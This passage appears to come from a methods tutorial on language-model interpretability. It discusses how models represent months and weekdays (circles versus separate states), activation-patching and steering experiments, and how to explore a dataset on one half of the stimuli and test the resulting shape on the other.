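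To separate these hypotheses, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems. After they copied from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8, or sometimes 114. Across all month questions, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers. The model therefore adds first and converts the sum to a month afterward, although the months form a circle at the word "August". Like the choice of months for the line and circle targets, this test works because it includes cases where the hypotheses disagree, which here are the questions that pass December.

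RSA on the seven days of the week can't show whether the positions between two days mean anything. The RDM contains only 21 distances, and a continuous ring predicts the same distances as seven separate states arranged in a ring. Similarly, RSA can't distinguish the line from the circle using only January to July.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through the activations for the days of the week in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activations along this curve, the model's answer changed gradually from one day to the next. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two days, the answer jumped between days that are not adjacent. The curve predicted the model's behaviour better than the straight line did.

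In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the experiment in layer 2 of the same model. There, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as one would expect from seven separate states. They argue that layer 28 is so close to the output that any gradual change in the activations shows up directly in the answer.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the intermediate positions represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" move a day towards its neighbours, which suggests that the ring encodes time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction outside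 the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activations towards the centre of the ring rather than along it.

This is good evidence against a continuous ring for weekdays, but it may not extend to colour or other properties that are continuous. The low sensitivity near each day is weaker evidence than the other results, since researchers don't yet know what causes it. Gupta and colleagues found that weekday names among the model's possible next words account for much of the pattern.

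### Looking for geometry that nobody predicted

A test that compares only targets chosen in advance can miss a geometry that nobody thought of. For example, a researcher who tested only a line and a cluster target would not have discovered that the months form a circle. One of those targets would have scored higher, and the result might have looked conclusive.

This is a good reason to explore the data, and Engels and colleagues found their circles that way. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For GPT-2, they grouped similar directions into 1,000 clusters and measured whether each cluster's activations formed a pattern that doesn't break down into simpler features. The clusters for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on this measure. They then used the interventions to test whether models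 use the circles for weekdays and months.

Exploration becomes a problem when researchers test a shape on the data that suggested it. If they try 20 targets unrelated to the data at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant. Someone who looks at a plot and then writes a target to match has in effect tried many shapes without counting them.

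The solution is to explore one set of stimuli and test the target on another. A researcher with thousands of nouns can plot half of them, write a target for the pattern in the plot, and score it on the other half. Gupta and colleagues did something similar with text from the web, using a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the weekday ring and the other two-thirds to see where the activations fell in that plane.

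There are only twelve months, so splitting them would leave too few to reveal a ring. Researchers can instead find the shape with one set of sentences and test it with another, to check whether the ring depends on the original wording. They can also find it in weekdays and test it in months, to check whether it is peculiar to weekdays.

Exploring one half of the stimuli and testing on the other protects against chance patterns but not against features that vary together in both halves. If longer nouns are also rarer throughout the language, a target based on length may fit both halves even when the representations reflect only rarity. A target found through exploration therefore needs the same checks as any other, starting with its correlation with the rival targets on the second half.
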